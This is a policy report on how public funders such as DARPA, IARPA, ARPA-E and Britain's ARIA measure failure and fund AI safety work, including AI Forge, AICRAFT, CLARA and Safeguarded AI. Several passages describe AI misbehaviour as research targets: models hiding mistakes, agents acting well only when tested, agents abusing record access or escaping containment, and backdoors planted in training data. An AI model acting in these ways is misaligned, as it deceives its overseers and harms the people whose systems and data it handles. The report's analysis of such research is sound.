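The failure rates usually quoted for DARPA are not based on a dataset. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Adam Russell, a former DARPA manager who now runs the X-Labs programme, mentions an "unofficial consensus" that between 5 and 30 percent of an ARPA's programmes should succeed. This is an opinion about how much risk an agency should take, and Russell cites no count of actual outcomes. The software company IdeaScale says, also without a visible source, that DARPA's most famous technologies account for less than 1 percent of the agency's projects. Even if that figure were accurate, it would not be a success rate, because a technology can be very useful without becoming famous.

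The figure for IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is much higher. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, put its success rate at 70 percent and thought that was too high, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). That rate would be remarkable if success meant changing how intelligence agencies work, but not if it meant meeting technical targets.

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The auditors could not give a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a programme that DARPA had labelled "follow-on development" but GAO counted as a failure to transition because its funding had ended. Even a perfect count would have missed any programmes that DARPA had abandoned, since the sample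 included only successfully completed ones.

An agency can avoid that gap by following everything it starts in a given year. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, of the Potomac Institute, a defence think tank, did this for 18 programmes that DARPA began in fiscal year 1991. They tracked each one until it delivered something, failed or went on to further development with a military service. This method is much better than their list of 124 DARPA programmes that made the transition, because you can't calculate a rate from successes alone. But with only 18 programmes, a single result changes the rate by more than 5 percentage points.

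Outside researchers have had little chance to build a larger dataset. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives.

Other Pentagon programmes have clearer records, partly because they take on easier work. The Rapid Innovation Program pays to finish promising technologies for military use. GAO checked 44 of its completed projects and found that half had reached a user. In a separate GAO review, programmes that mostly choose fairly mature technology reported an average transition rate of over 70 percent. An agency could therefore get a low failure rate by choosing projects that are almost finished.

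### The rates side by side

| Portfolio | What counts as failure | Failure rate | Out of | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Any quarter below green | 91% | 234 or 440 projects | Includes brief delays |
| ARPA-E | Any red quarter | 39% | 234 or 440 projects | Managers can change milestones |
| ARPA-E | Early termination | 6% | 440 projects | About 11% if the total is 234 |
| ARPA-E | No commercial step | 68% | 165 projects | Later sales and investment |
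| ARPA-E | No publication, patent application or commercial step | 25% | 165 projects | Whether anyone used the results |
| DARPA | No transition | No reliable rate | 150 programmes | Inconsistent definitions |
| ARPAs in general | Not a "hit" | 70–95% | No count | An opinion about the right level of risk |
| Rapid Innovation Program | No military user | 50% | 44 projects | Most projects were still running |
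| Pentagon transition programmes | No transition | Under 30% | Programmes that kept track | Self-reported, mostly mature technology |

In-Q-Tel, Business Finland and the focused research organisations do not fit easily into this table. In-Q-Tel measures success by pilots and adoptions, which are a form of transition. Its comparable failure rate would be the share of its more than 850 investments that never produced something a government user kept. Its profits from selling shares would not measure this, because a start-up can make money without being useful to a spy agency.

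When Business Finland writes off part of a loan, the project has probably failed. But a company can repay a loan from other income after its project fails, and a failed project funded by a grant leaves no bad debt. The studies of Tekes measured its effect on the average company, not the share of projects that worked.

An FRO plans to close, so closure is not a sign of failure. It may close on schedule after handing its tool to a permanent owner, or stay open because it failed to find one. Convergent had launched only 12 FROs by April 2026, so one failure would change the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

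### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Suppose a safety agency funds 20 projects at $2 million each, and each has a 10 percent chance of success. On average, two will succeed, but there is about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that all 20 will fail. For an agency that chose worse projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail would be 36 percent. Twenty failures in a row are therefore only weak evidence that an agency chose badly. To get the risk of having no successes below 1 percent, the better agency would need to fund 44 projects, at a cost of $88 million.

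Stopping projects early can improve the odds. If the manager stops ten of the 20 after they have spent a quarter of their budgets, the $1.5 million left in each adds up to $15 million, enough for seven new projects with $1 million to spare. If the manager stops only projects that would have failed anyway, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 2.7 and the chance of having none falls to about 6 percent. If the manager chooses the ten at random, however, the expected number falls to 1.7, because the agency loses one expected success and gains only 0.7.

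The manager can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop a project. Once a quarter of the budget is spent, finishing the project costs another $1.5 million. Spent on new projects, that money would buy a 7.5 percent chance of success, so the manager should stop the old project only if its chance of success has fallen below that. The threshold drops to 5 percent when half the budget is left and 2.5 percent when a quarter is left. Finishing a struggling project that is nearly done can therefore make sense, which may be one reason ARPA-E extended more projects than it cut.

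These calculations assume that projects fail independently, which may be wrong for alignment research. Suppose all 20 projects rely on one theory that has a 50 percent chance of being right. Each project has a 20 percent chance of success if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each project still has a 10 percent chance overall, and the average is still two successes, but the chance that every project fails rises from 12 percent to 51 percent.

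Politicians may judge a funder by individual failures before its overall results are known. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don't Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation* gives the example of the Energy Department's loan office, which lost about $1 billion on nearly $36 billion in loans and guarantees, or under 3 percent, and collected more than $4 billion in interest. Comparing the interest with the losses leaves out the government's own borrowing costs. Despite the low loss rate, the public mostly remembers Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt two years after receiving a $535 million guarantee. The Center recommends releasing money in stages, with clear conditions for moving to the next one, so that less has been spent when a project fails.

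### Useful failures in safety research

A safety project can miss its targets and still be worth the money. If a university team finds that an alignment method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the finding saves other laboratories from wasting time on that method. But if the project's milestone was a more honest model, it would get a red rating as soon as the results came in. It would also have no transition, because nobody would adopt the method.

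Gerbi argues that a project fails only if nobody shares its findings. She approved an effort at ARPA-E to settle whether cold fusion, a supposed way of producing nuclear energy near room temperature, is real. A firm negative answer would be useful because other funders could stop wondering about it.

A safety agency could write its milestones the same way. It could require a team to establish, within a year and on three different models, whether a method halves the number of mistakes a model hides, rather than require the team to achieve that reduction. A clear yes or a clear no would meet the milestone. The team would miss it if it ran too few trials to tell, or if its results were too muddled for anyone else to use.

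An agency could abuse this standard by describing every disappointment as a lesson. As a check, Russell proposes estimating each project's risk in advance and then tracking how many fail. If managers gave each of 50 projects a 20 percent chance of success, about ten should succeed. If 30 succeed, the managers are choosing safer work than they claim, and if only two do, they are too optimistic. Russell admits that agencies have a reason to avoid keeping such records, since critics could use them to attack the agency.

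Some successes in AI safety will be hard to see for years. A good test prevents accidents, but nobody can count how many it prevented without knowing how many would have happened otherwise. A method for overseeing systems more capable than people cannot be properly tested until such systems exist. Until then, an agency has to rely on substitute tests, such as whether the method finds faults that another team has planted.

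### False success

The most dangerous outcome is a test that wrongly reassures people. A project that produces one can meet its milestones, run to its planned end and find plenty of users, and still do harm.

Suppose hospitals want to use 100 AI agents, ten of which would abuse their access to patient records. Without a test, the hospitals trust none of the agents, so they limit what every agent can do. The ten bad agents each cause $1 million in damage, for a total of $10 million. Then a public agency funds a test that catches eight of the ten, and the hospitals give full access to every agent that passes. With that access, each bad agent causes $10 million in damage. The two bad agents that the test missed therefore cause $20 million in damage, twice the total without the test.

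The test would have to catch 90 percent to keep the damage at $10 million, and catching 95 percent would halve that on average. More capable agents with full access would do more useful work, which might justify some extra damage. But hospitals that thought the test caught everything would be making that choice unknowingly. The real catch rate could also be lower than the published one if the agents behave well only when they recognise a test.

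The usual measures would not reveal the problem, because they would count each hospital that adopted the test as another successful transition, even though each adoption would add to the damage. By contrast, when an unproven battery fails, its backers usually lose money and no one else is worse off.

Gerbi thinks that standards offices should not take the risks an ARPA takes, because they need to be confident that whatever they release is ready. For AI safety, this is a reason to have different bodies develop tests and approve them. An innovation agency could fund ten risky ideas for tests and expect most to fail, while a body such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute decided, much more cautiously, whether any of them was good enough to rely on.

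Matheny said a quarter of IARPA's budget went on test and evaluation, according to ClearanceJobs. The imaginary $30 million laboratory for testing AI agents set aside $2 million, or about 7 percent, for outside teams to try to cheat its tests. At IARPA's rate, it would spend $7.5 million on such checks. The agency should publicly withdraw any test that stops working.

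## What DARPA has funded in AI safety

DARPA already works with a standards body on risky ideas for testing AI. In June 2026 it launched AI Forge, a programme for university researchers, with the NSF and CAISI as partners. Earlier that year it backed AICRAFT, which lends engineers to alignment researchers, and invited proposals for CLARA, which aims to build AI systems whose reasoning people can check.

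### Earlier work on explainable and robust AI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. Its researchers developed ways to show why an AI system made a decision, such as highlighting the parts of a photograph that led it to identify a truck. They also checked whether these explanations helped people use the systems well. Kitware, which later won DARPA's $3.7 million evaluation contract, gathered some of the methods into an open-source toolkit that is still available.

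A later programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with attacks such as a printed pattern that hides a person from an AI camera. GARD's teams built defences and a platform, Armory, for testing them. In 2024 DARPA began handing these tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The programme also helped develop IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences that engineers still use.

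Investors have little reason to fund free tools like these. But both programmes worked mostly on systems that classify images and other data, and highlighting parts of a photograph does not explain why an AI agent failed two hours into a task. DARPA now says that many interpretability methods show only which features mattered to a decision, whereas military users need to know what inside the model caused it.

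### How AI Forge began

AI Forge started as one line in America's AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published in July 2025. The line told DARPA to lead a research programme with CAISI and the NSF on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means working out why an AI system behaves as it does;
- control, which means keeping a system within the limits people set, even if it has learned different goals;
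- adversarial robustness, which means keeping a system working properly while someone attacks it.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each of three subjects. DARPA's list of participants includes no university researchers, although universities are meant to do the research.

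Matthew Marge, the programme manager, thinks neither frontier companies nor universities could do this research alone. The companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, while universities do deeper research and train new researchers. DARPA wants the two to work together on problems that industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial use.

DARPA does not expect all of these problems to stay unprofitable. It hopes that early public research will reduce the risk enough for frontier companies to start investing in them. DARPA also tells the companies that taking part will improve their standing with national security agencies and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. Companies that may later have to pass the tests are therefore helping to choose what researchers study, which creates a risk of capture.

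### Do the 15 challenges lack a buyer?

DARPA's commercial argument is less convincing for some challenges, such as finding out why an AI system failed after a long series of actions, without seeing inside the model. A frontier company can look inside its own models, so it has less need for such a method. Accident investigators and independent evaluators would need it badly, but there are too few of them to support a large business.

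Another challenge is to defend AI systems against attackers who keep probing them for weaknesses. This is the part of AI Forge where public money is most likely to replace private money, because venture-backed companies already sell products for this. DARPA says it will complement commercial work instead of duplicating it, and there may well be basic questions that start-ups don't work on.

Some of the work could also make AI more powerful. One of the 15 challenges concerns systems that keep learning during use. An enemy could corrupt these systems by feeding them bad data. DARPA holds that their benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make them secure. Doing so would also make them more practical, and a funder worried about the pace of AI development would first have asked whether that was a good idea.

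DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. The second list has nine challenges under four headings, one of which, AI assurance, is new. Assurance means having good enough evidence to trust a system for a particular job and to keep trusting it as conditions change. According to GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, the list also includes a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research on their own. By the time of the second list, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

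The assurance heading includes a central problem in alignment, which is how people can check scientific results they could not have produced themselves. DARPA listed a version of this problem under interpretability in the first cycle. A working method would be useful to every laboratory and government that relies on AI research, so no single buyer has reason to pay its full value.

Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field, but DARPA will probably revise the list twice before a 12-month project ends. A team could finish its work after DARPA has shifted its focus to other questions.

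### From abstract to award

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how universities compete for "Project Ventures", the programme's name for its research projects:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum, which had 129 member institutions in August 2026.
2. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the competition, sends members a call for abstracts. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
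3. The programme's Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their ideas, in person or online, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winning university. The team then has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

A council makes the final choice, rather than a programme manager as in the usual ARPA model. This should protect the programme from one person's pet theory, but may make it harder for an odd idea to win.

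The limit of one abstract per university could matter more. A university with eight AI safety groups gets one entry, the same as a university with one group. If a university sends several abstracts, Riverside Research considers only the first valid one. University administrators must also endorse the entry, so they make the first selection and may prefer a famous professor's conventional proposal to a junior colleague's unusual one.

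Each project has one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20 percent of their time on it. That person and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can serve as technical lead but not as principal investigator. All foreign participants, including permanent residents, need approval before they take part in the pitch phase.

Only American universities and military academies can apply, so many people who already do the neglected work DARPA is funding cannot lead a project. An independent safety laboratory such as FAR.AI or Redwood Research could at most join a university's team as a subcontractor, if Riverside Research agreed. National laboratories cannot take part at all.

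AI Forge's licensing rules are much better for the public than In-Q-Tel's approach, under which companies can keep their methods to themselves. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information that opened the programme to universities, told those unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond. Winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. A hospital could then use, without paying, a tool that DARPA had funded for the navy.

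### Small awards for one year

DARPA initially suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but capped them at $1.5 million in the first cycle, including salaries and overheads. At a university that adds 60 percent to direct costs for overheads, that leaves about $940,000 for the research itself. Computing didn't count toward the cap, and DARPA set no fixed limit on how much a team could request. This is valuable to academics, who can rarely afford to run large experiments on the newest models.

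Ordinary military research grants can provide the same annual funding as AI Forge for longer. In October 2026 the Department of War gave 20 university teams an average of $7.5 million each over five years, or $1.5 million a year, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). Five years is long enough to support a doctoral student from start to finish. An AI Forge team that spent three months hiring would have only nine months left for research.

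The programme therefore suits a group that already has its staff and a partly working idea. Such a group could build a prototype of the hospital test for AI agents in a year, but it could not do the work of the hypothetical 16-person laboratory, whose first year alone would cost more than three times the maximum award.

It is too early to judge the results. The first call had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the programme's website showed no active projects or published outcomes at that time. GovSignals also named no winners when it posted the second list of challenges. A project that started in September 2026 would not have to demonstrate results until September 2027.

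DARPA could use the wait to plan a test of whether its funding supports work that would otherwise go unfunded. With one entry per university, it will have a complete record of the ideas it turned down. It could ask the rejected teams a year later whether they had found other money, and whether it came from a charity, a company or another agency.

### AICRAFT: two weeks to test an idea

AICRAFT, a project that the software company AE Studio runs for DARPA, tests both alignment ideas and a way of researching them. AE Studio thinks alignment researchers have more ideas than time to try them, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers are much easier to find. In early 2026 it invited researchers to apply for help from a team of its engineers.

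AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each one a two-week sprint. Each researcher would spend about four hours guiding the work, for a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers put in at least 60 hours. If a sprint went well, the company could recommend it to DARPA for a three-month extension.

Applicants had to describe in 500 words what they hoped to learn within two weeks. AE Studio selected the applicants and said it wanted ideas that would probably go untested otherwise, for example because an employer or the usual funders did not support them. Additionality is therefore part of the selection, although AE Studio has to rely on what applicants say about it. AE Studio also considered a sprint useful if it quickly proved an idea wrong, so AICRAFT can fund negative results that investors and Business Finland would struggle to support.

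Two weeks is enough to answer some questions. Suppose a researcher has trained one small model to admit its mistakes and wants to know whether the method works on three others. The engineers could repeat the training and count the mistakes each model fails to admit. If the method failed on all three, the researcher would have saved months of work. If it succeeded, nobody would know whether it worked on a much larger model, or whether the models had learned to admit only the mistakes the test looked for. The possible three-month extension would help with those questions but is too short to settle them.

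Applications closed on 27 March 2026. In November, AE Studio's website had no AICRAFT results. The company advertised that government marketplaces, including one of DARPA's, had assessed its work as "awardable". This status makes it easier for agencies to hire the company but is not evidence that the sprints succeeded.

Vaiana, AE Studio's research director, lists a newer government-funded programme that also has six researchers and two-week sprints, but requires applicants to address one of six questions AE Studio has chosen. The repeat suggests that someone in government thought the format was worth funding again. Fixed questions should make the results easier to compare, but they leave less room for the unfamiliar ideas AICRAFT was meant to find. Publishing the results of all six original sprints, including the failures, would let other funders judge whether to copy the format.

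### CLARA: AI that can show its reasoning

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) tries to combine two kinds of AI. Machine learning finds patterns in data but cannot easly show why a conclusion follows. Automated reasoning starts from explicit rules and facts and can show each step to a conclusion. DARPA's *CLARA* argues that industry usually tacks reasoning software onto a language model, which gives only weak assurance that the whole system will behave as intended. DARPA wants researchers to design the learning and reasoning parts together.

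A hospital could use such a system to set drug doses. Machine learning would use untidy medical records to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and the reasoning software would apply the rules for each drug. A doctor could then read the steps that led to the dose. But if the machine learning misjudged the kidneys of two patients in every 100, the system would give valid arguments for the wrong dose in those two cases. CLARA can make the reasoning easier to check, but as with the proofs in HACMS, a valid proof can still reach a wrong conclusion if it starts from false premises.

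In DARPA's CLARA programme, some teams develop new methods and others gather the best of them into a shared software library (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). A team can receive up to $2 million for both phases, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The grants website Granted AI says that universities, non-profits and small businesses could apply, and that all the software must carry a permissive open-source licence.

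DARPA also moved quickly. It planned to sign contracts about four months after publishing the call, and extended its deadlines by only a week. The expected start date was 22 June (DARPA, 2026). By comparison, more than a year passed between the Action Plan and the close of AI Forge's first call.

The intended uses of DARPA's CLARA programme range from military command to medicine, finance and law. A free library that helps all of these fields is a public good. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), programme manager Benjamin Grosof describes the research as creating new foundations, which makes it too early for most investors.

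CLARA does less for the alignment of today's most capable models. Frontier companies build these around very large language models and would have to change their designs to get the full benefit. They may prefer to keep adding reasoning tools after the model is built, even if the result is harder to verify. In that case, only makers of smaller, specialised systems might adopt CLARA's software, even if it is good.

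### A very small part of DARPA's budget

DARPA's annual budget exceeds $4 billion, and the agency expects to make "several" AI Forge awards a year. Five awards at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would cost $7.5 million, or about 0.2 percent of a $4 billion budget. Twenty would cost $30 million, or 0.75 percent, excluding computing costs.

The other two programmes would add little. CLARA would cost $20 million over the life of the programme if it paid ten teams the maximum. AICRAFT promised a total of at least 360 hours of engineering across its six sprints, or about nine weeks' work for one person.

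These figures leave out related research, such as Kitware's evaluation contract and DARPA's continuing work on verified software. Even so, DARPA has begun cautiously. HACMS spent US$18 million on its aircraft team alone, equal to 12 AI Forge awards of the maximum size. IFP's proposed $250 million pilot for an AI Security Office would take about 6 percent of DARPA's budget, so the agency could afford a much larger programme if its leaders or Congress wanted one.

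Small awards make sense while nobody knows which ideas work, and are a problem only if DARPA has no larger award ready for those that succeed. AI Forge's published rules describe a final demonstration but no second stage, so a team with a promising prototype may have to find another funder or hope that a frontier company takes it up.

### Where military and public needs differ

Much of AI Forge concerns faults that would worry a hospital manager as much as a naval commander, including hidden triggers planted in training data, agents that behave well only during tests, and agents that break out of the restricted systems meant to contain them. The military has unusually strong reasons to pay for this work, because its systems face determined attackers and a rare failure could kill people. The open licences allow everyone else to benefit from it too.

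Their needs differ more over speed. DARPA wants to contain AI agents "without degrading mission effectiveness". Suppose one method blocks 99 percent of an agent's dangerous actions but doubles the time the agent takes, because a person must approve every serious step. Another blocks 90 percent and causes no delay. A hospital would probably choose the slower method for prescribing drugs, while a warship under missile attack might need the faster one. DARPA suggests, as a compromise, requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, but on a warship those may be the most urgent.

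DARPA also defines good behaviour as following the operator's intent. This definition leaves out how an AI system should treat other people, such as a patient whose records it handles, and whether it should refuse an unlawful order. Civilian funders would have to pay for most research on those questions and on harms to ordinary users.

The military would benefit from knowing how to align systems far more capable than people, but alignment theory fits DARPA poorly because a team working on the mathematics may have nothing to demonstrate after 12 months. DARPA will pay for some theory when it leads to working software, as its CLARA program shows.

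The largest gap is independent scrutiny of AI companies. AI Forge may produce excellent tools for this, since a method for diagnosing a model's failures from the outside would let evaluators work without the company's help. But the programme pays universities to develop methods, not to test named products every year and publish the results. It also relies on frontier companies for expertise and access to models, so a team that embarrassed one of them could make the next project harder to arrange.

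The armed forces have their own reason to keep flaws in AI models secret. If researchers found a phrase that made a widely used model ignore its restrictions, and the navy ran the same model on its ships, the navy would want the company to fix the flaw before any enemy heard of it. Banks and hospitals that use the model would want to know at once so that they could switch it off. A short delay for repairs is normal in computer security, but a military customer might want a much longer one, or no publication at all. AI Forge's research is unclassified and its software should be open, which protects the publication of methods. But regular public tests of companies' products need a funder that does not rely on those products in war.

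## What Britain's public funders have paid for in AI safety

ARIA and Britain's AI Security Institute are civilian bodies, so neither has to put military needs first. ARIA has set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The AI Security Institute, part of a government department, leads the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research. Both have changed their plans since they started.

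### Why ARIA chose mathematical guarantees

ARIA expects each programme to pass three tests. It must seek something that changes people's view of what is possible or valuable, it must have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and it must be unlikely to succeed without ARIA (additionality).

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original case for the programme, which Dalrymple then directed. He thought ordinary evaluations gave too little assurance. Evaluators put a limited set of questions to a model and look for dangerous answers. Finding one shows there is a problem, but they learn much less from finding none, because a user may word a request differently or build the model into a larger system that nobody tested. Attacks by skilled testers have the same gap and are slow because they need people.

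Dalrymple wanted a mathematical guarantee that would cover every situation an AI system might plausibly meet. He argued that funding this goal would support work unlikely to happen otherwise, since very little research aimed at it. Most people, he wrote, considered it either impossible or too slow to be worthwhile.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would make sure another AI acted only within agreed safety limits. Building one would take four steps:

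1. Experts and AI models together write a mathematical model of the place where the AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and define the harm it must avoid.
2. Engineers train an AI controller whose behaviour is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller will stay within the limits.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. If it is valid, people can put the controller to work.

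People don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, because the proof is easy to check even if it was hard to find, like the solution to a sudoku.

In one of Dalrymple's examples of a safety limit, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. For instance, an AI might run a power grid where blackouts injure someone in 150 of every million possible winters. If the same people would have been hurt anyway in 90 of those winters, the AI is responsible for the other 60, or 0.6 in 10,000, so it meets the limit. A proof would go further than this count, because it would have to hold for every starting condition in the model.

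The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models, and he looked for uses that scientists already understood well, such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Nobody could write a comparable model for a less understood use, such as a teenager's conversation with a chatbot.

He also hoped that, if the method worked, the main developers of advanced AI might agree to use superhuman systems only with such guarantees until society could defend itself against rogue AI. In his simplified model of their choices, agreement depended on how long they had to wait and what they gained meanwhile. He aimed for a wait of less than 15 years, during which AI with these guarantees would deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

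### The first awards

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection from sceptics. The first would build mathematical languages and software, to show that people can precisely define safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that met such definitions, to show that they could still be competitive. The third would put these systems to use, to show that organisations would choose them over ordinary AI.

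The theory projects came first. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for applicants, advertised up to £3.5 million for the first year and 10 to 16 expected awards. ARIA eventually funded more projects than that. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22, led by universities in Britain, Italy and Estonia, by small research organisations and by two independent researchers. Their subjects include probability, logic and category theory, the mathematical study of how structures fit together.

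Almost none of this work could attract a customer or suit AI Forge's one-year projects. ARIA planned to judge the theorists largely by how much other teams built on their work. That is sensible because theory lacks measurable targets, although a close group of researchers could cite one another generously without producing anything useful to outsiders. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the 22 projects have since closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety. Some may have finished, so the closures don't show how many failed.

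ARIA then offered £14.2 million to three to six teams of software developers to turn the theory into a platform that others could use, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA also sought economists, lawyers and political scientists to work out who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The early application projects were closer to commercial use. University of Oxford (2025) described one that would check AI used in business processes against safety benchmarks. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

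### A non-profit for £18 million

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's budget, to fund a new organisation to work on the second technical area. The organisation would adapt frontier models to write mathematical models of the world, find proofs and train controllers that those proofs could verify.

Dalrymple believed this work could make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse, so ARIA wanted the winner to keep its methods and models secure. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), barred companies and universities from running the work directly because ARIA doubted they could meet its standards for governance and security. A frontier company could take part by setting up a British non-profit with a separate board.

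Applicants could write up to ten pages about their technical plans and up to 40 about the organisation. They had to explain, for instance, how they would stop future profits from changing its mission. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, but anyone could apply by 1 October 2025.

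The new organisation would have had only two years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, to hire staff, secure computers and do the research. It would also have taken over maintenance of the programme's software platform in its last few months. ARIA had therefore planned for the platform's maintenance after the funding ended, but the plan depended on an organisation that did not exist yet.

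### The cancellation

ARIA never chose a winner for the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he had told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the application deadline.

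His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected commercial models to gain many of the skills that the programme's non-profit was meant to develop anyway, so he thought a dedicated team would add much less than he had assumed when he designed the programme.

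ARIA reversed a decision to spend £18 million on work that it no longer thought necessary, which few public funders could have done so easily. The reversal hurt applicants, who had prepared long proposals and asked other funders for conditional promises. If ARIA did this often, good teams might stop applying.

### The move to cybersecurity

In 2026, Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. That year ARIA also dropped a planned call for larger trials in areas such as energy and transport, according to the updated version of its *Safeguarded AI*. The existing trials would run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extending a few of the best.

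ARIA designed those trials when it still seemed possible that companies would keep high-risk AI from general release. In that case, a system with guarantees would have been a much safer way to use such AI than an open chat service. ARIA later concluded that events had disproved its assumption about release.

Ammann published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moved the £18 million into the programme's tools, which would now help large groups of AI agents write software and prove that it works correctly. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It would still finish at the end of 2027.

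This plan builds on DARPA's HACMS, whose founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann thinks AI can make the kind of proof used in HACMS easy enough to produce for much larger systems.

A £20 million call followed in the same month. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying software, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the team uses the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. Teams own the software they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps towards selling or deploying its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly.

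ARIA had expected to fund three to six building teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. It has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. ARIA is still accepting applications for a few more projects.

| Part of the programme | Announced funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 22 projects, at least seven now closed |
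| Software platform | £14.2 million | Continues, with broader aims |
| Non-profit for machine learning | £18 million | Cancelled, and the money moved to tools |
| Larger trials in energy, transport and similar fields | No figure announced | Cancelled before the call opened |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million, later £22 million | Eight projects |

### Prompt correction

These changes can be seen as the ARPA model working well. A programme manager noticed that the technology had changed and redirected the money before spending it. Later evidence supports his forecast about AI's skills. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which AI models had to write software and prove it correct. Models with no special training for the task solved 82 percent of the problems in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. AI has improved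 much since then. A new non-profit with £18 million would have had little chance of staying ahead of frontier companies.

ARIA's political judgment that an international agreement had become unlikely is harder to check, since nobody can measure the chance of one. But if ARIA was right, few developers would have adopted the gatekeeper, and perfecting it would have done little good.

The forecast about AI's skills covered only part of what ARIA had wanted from the non-profit. ARIA had also wanted a secure laboratory with a board committed to the public interest, and someone to maintain the software after 2027, neither of which a better commercial model provides. When ARIA corrected its technical approach, it lost the planned owner of its software. Ammann lists the tools' maintenance, standards and governance among the questions the programme still has to answer.

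### Drift towards paying customers

Alternatively, ARIA may have switched from a neglected problem to a popular one. In 2024 it described the programme's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". By 2026 the aim was to use AI agents to verify critical computer and physical systems. ARIA also moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

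A hospital could benefit from either version. Under the original plan, engineers might have tried to prove that an AI agent would almost never give a patient a dangerous dose. Under the new one, a team might prove that the agent cannot break out of the restricted system it runs in. That would protect the rest of the hospital's network, but the agent could still recommend the wrong dose through the channels it is allowed to use.

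Cybersecurity also has other funders. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported in October that the British government would spend more than twice Safeguarded AI's whole budget on defending against AI-enabled attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Both announcements came after ARIA's change of plan, so they do not explain it. They do make it harder to argue that nobody else would fund further work.

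ARIA argues that secure software is a public good worth at least £1 trillion a year. It takes an estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, assumes the cost has kept doubling every five years, and attributes 30 to 40 percent of it to attacks that proofs could stop. This estimate is for a complete solution, and eight projects will prevent only a small part of the damage. Losses this large also give banks, cloud companies and governments a strong reason to pay for protection themselves.

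Whether they would pay depends on the software. Two of ARIA's suggested targets show the difference:

- Software that decides which devices may join a company's private network already has commercial suppliers, including Tailscale and Cloudflare. ARIA notes that their widely used products have no formal proof. A supplier could charge more for a version that did, so public money might replace private investment.
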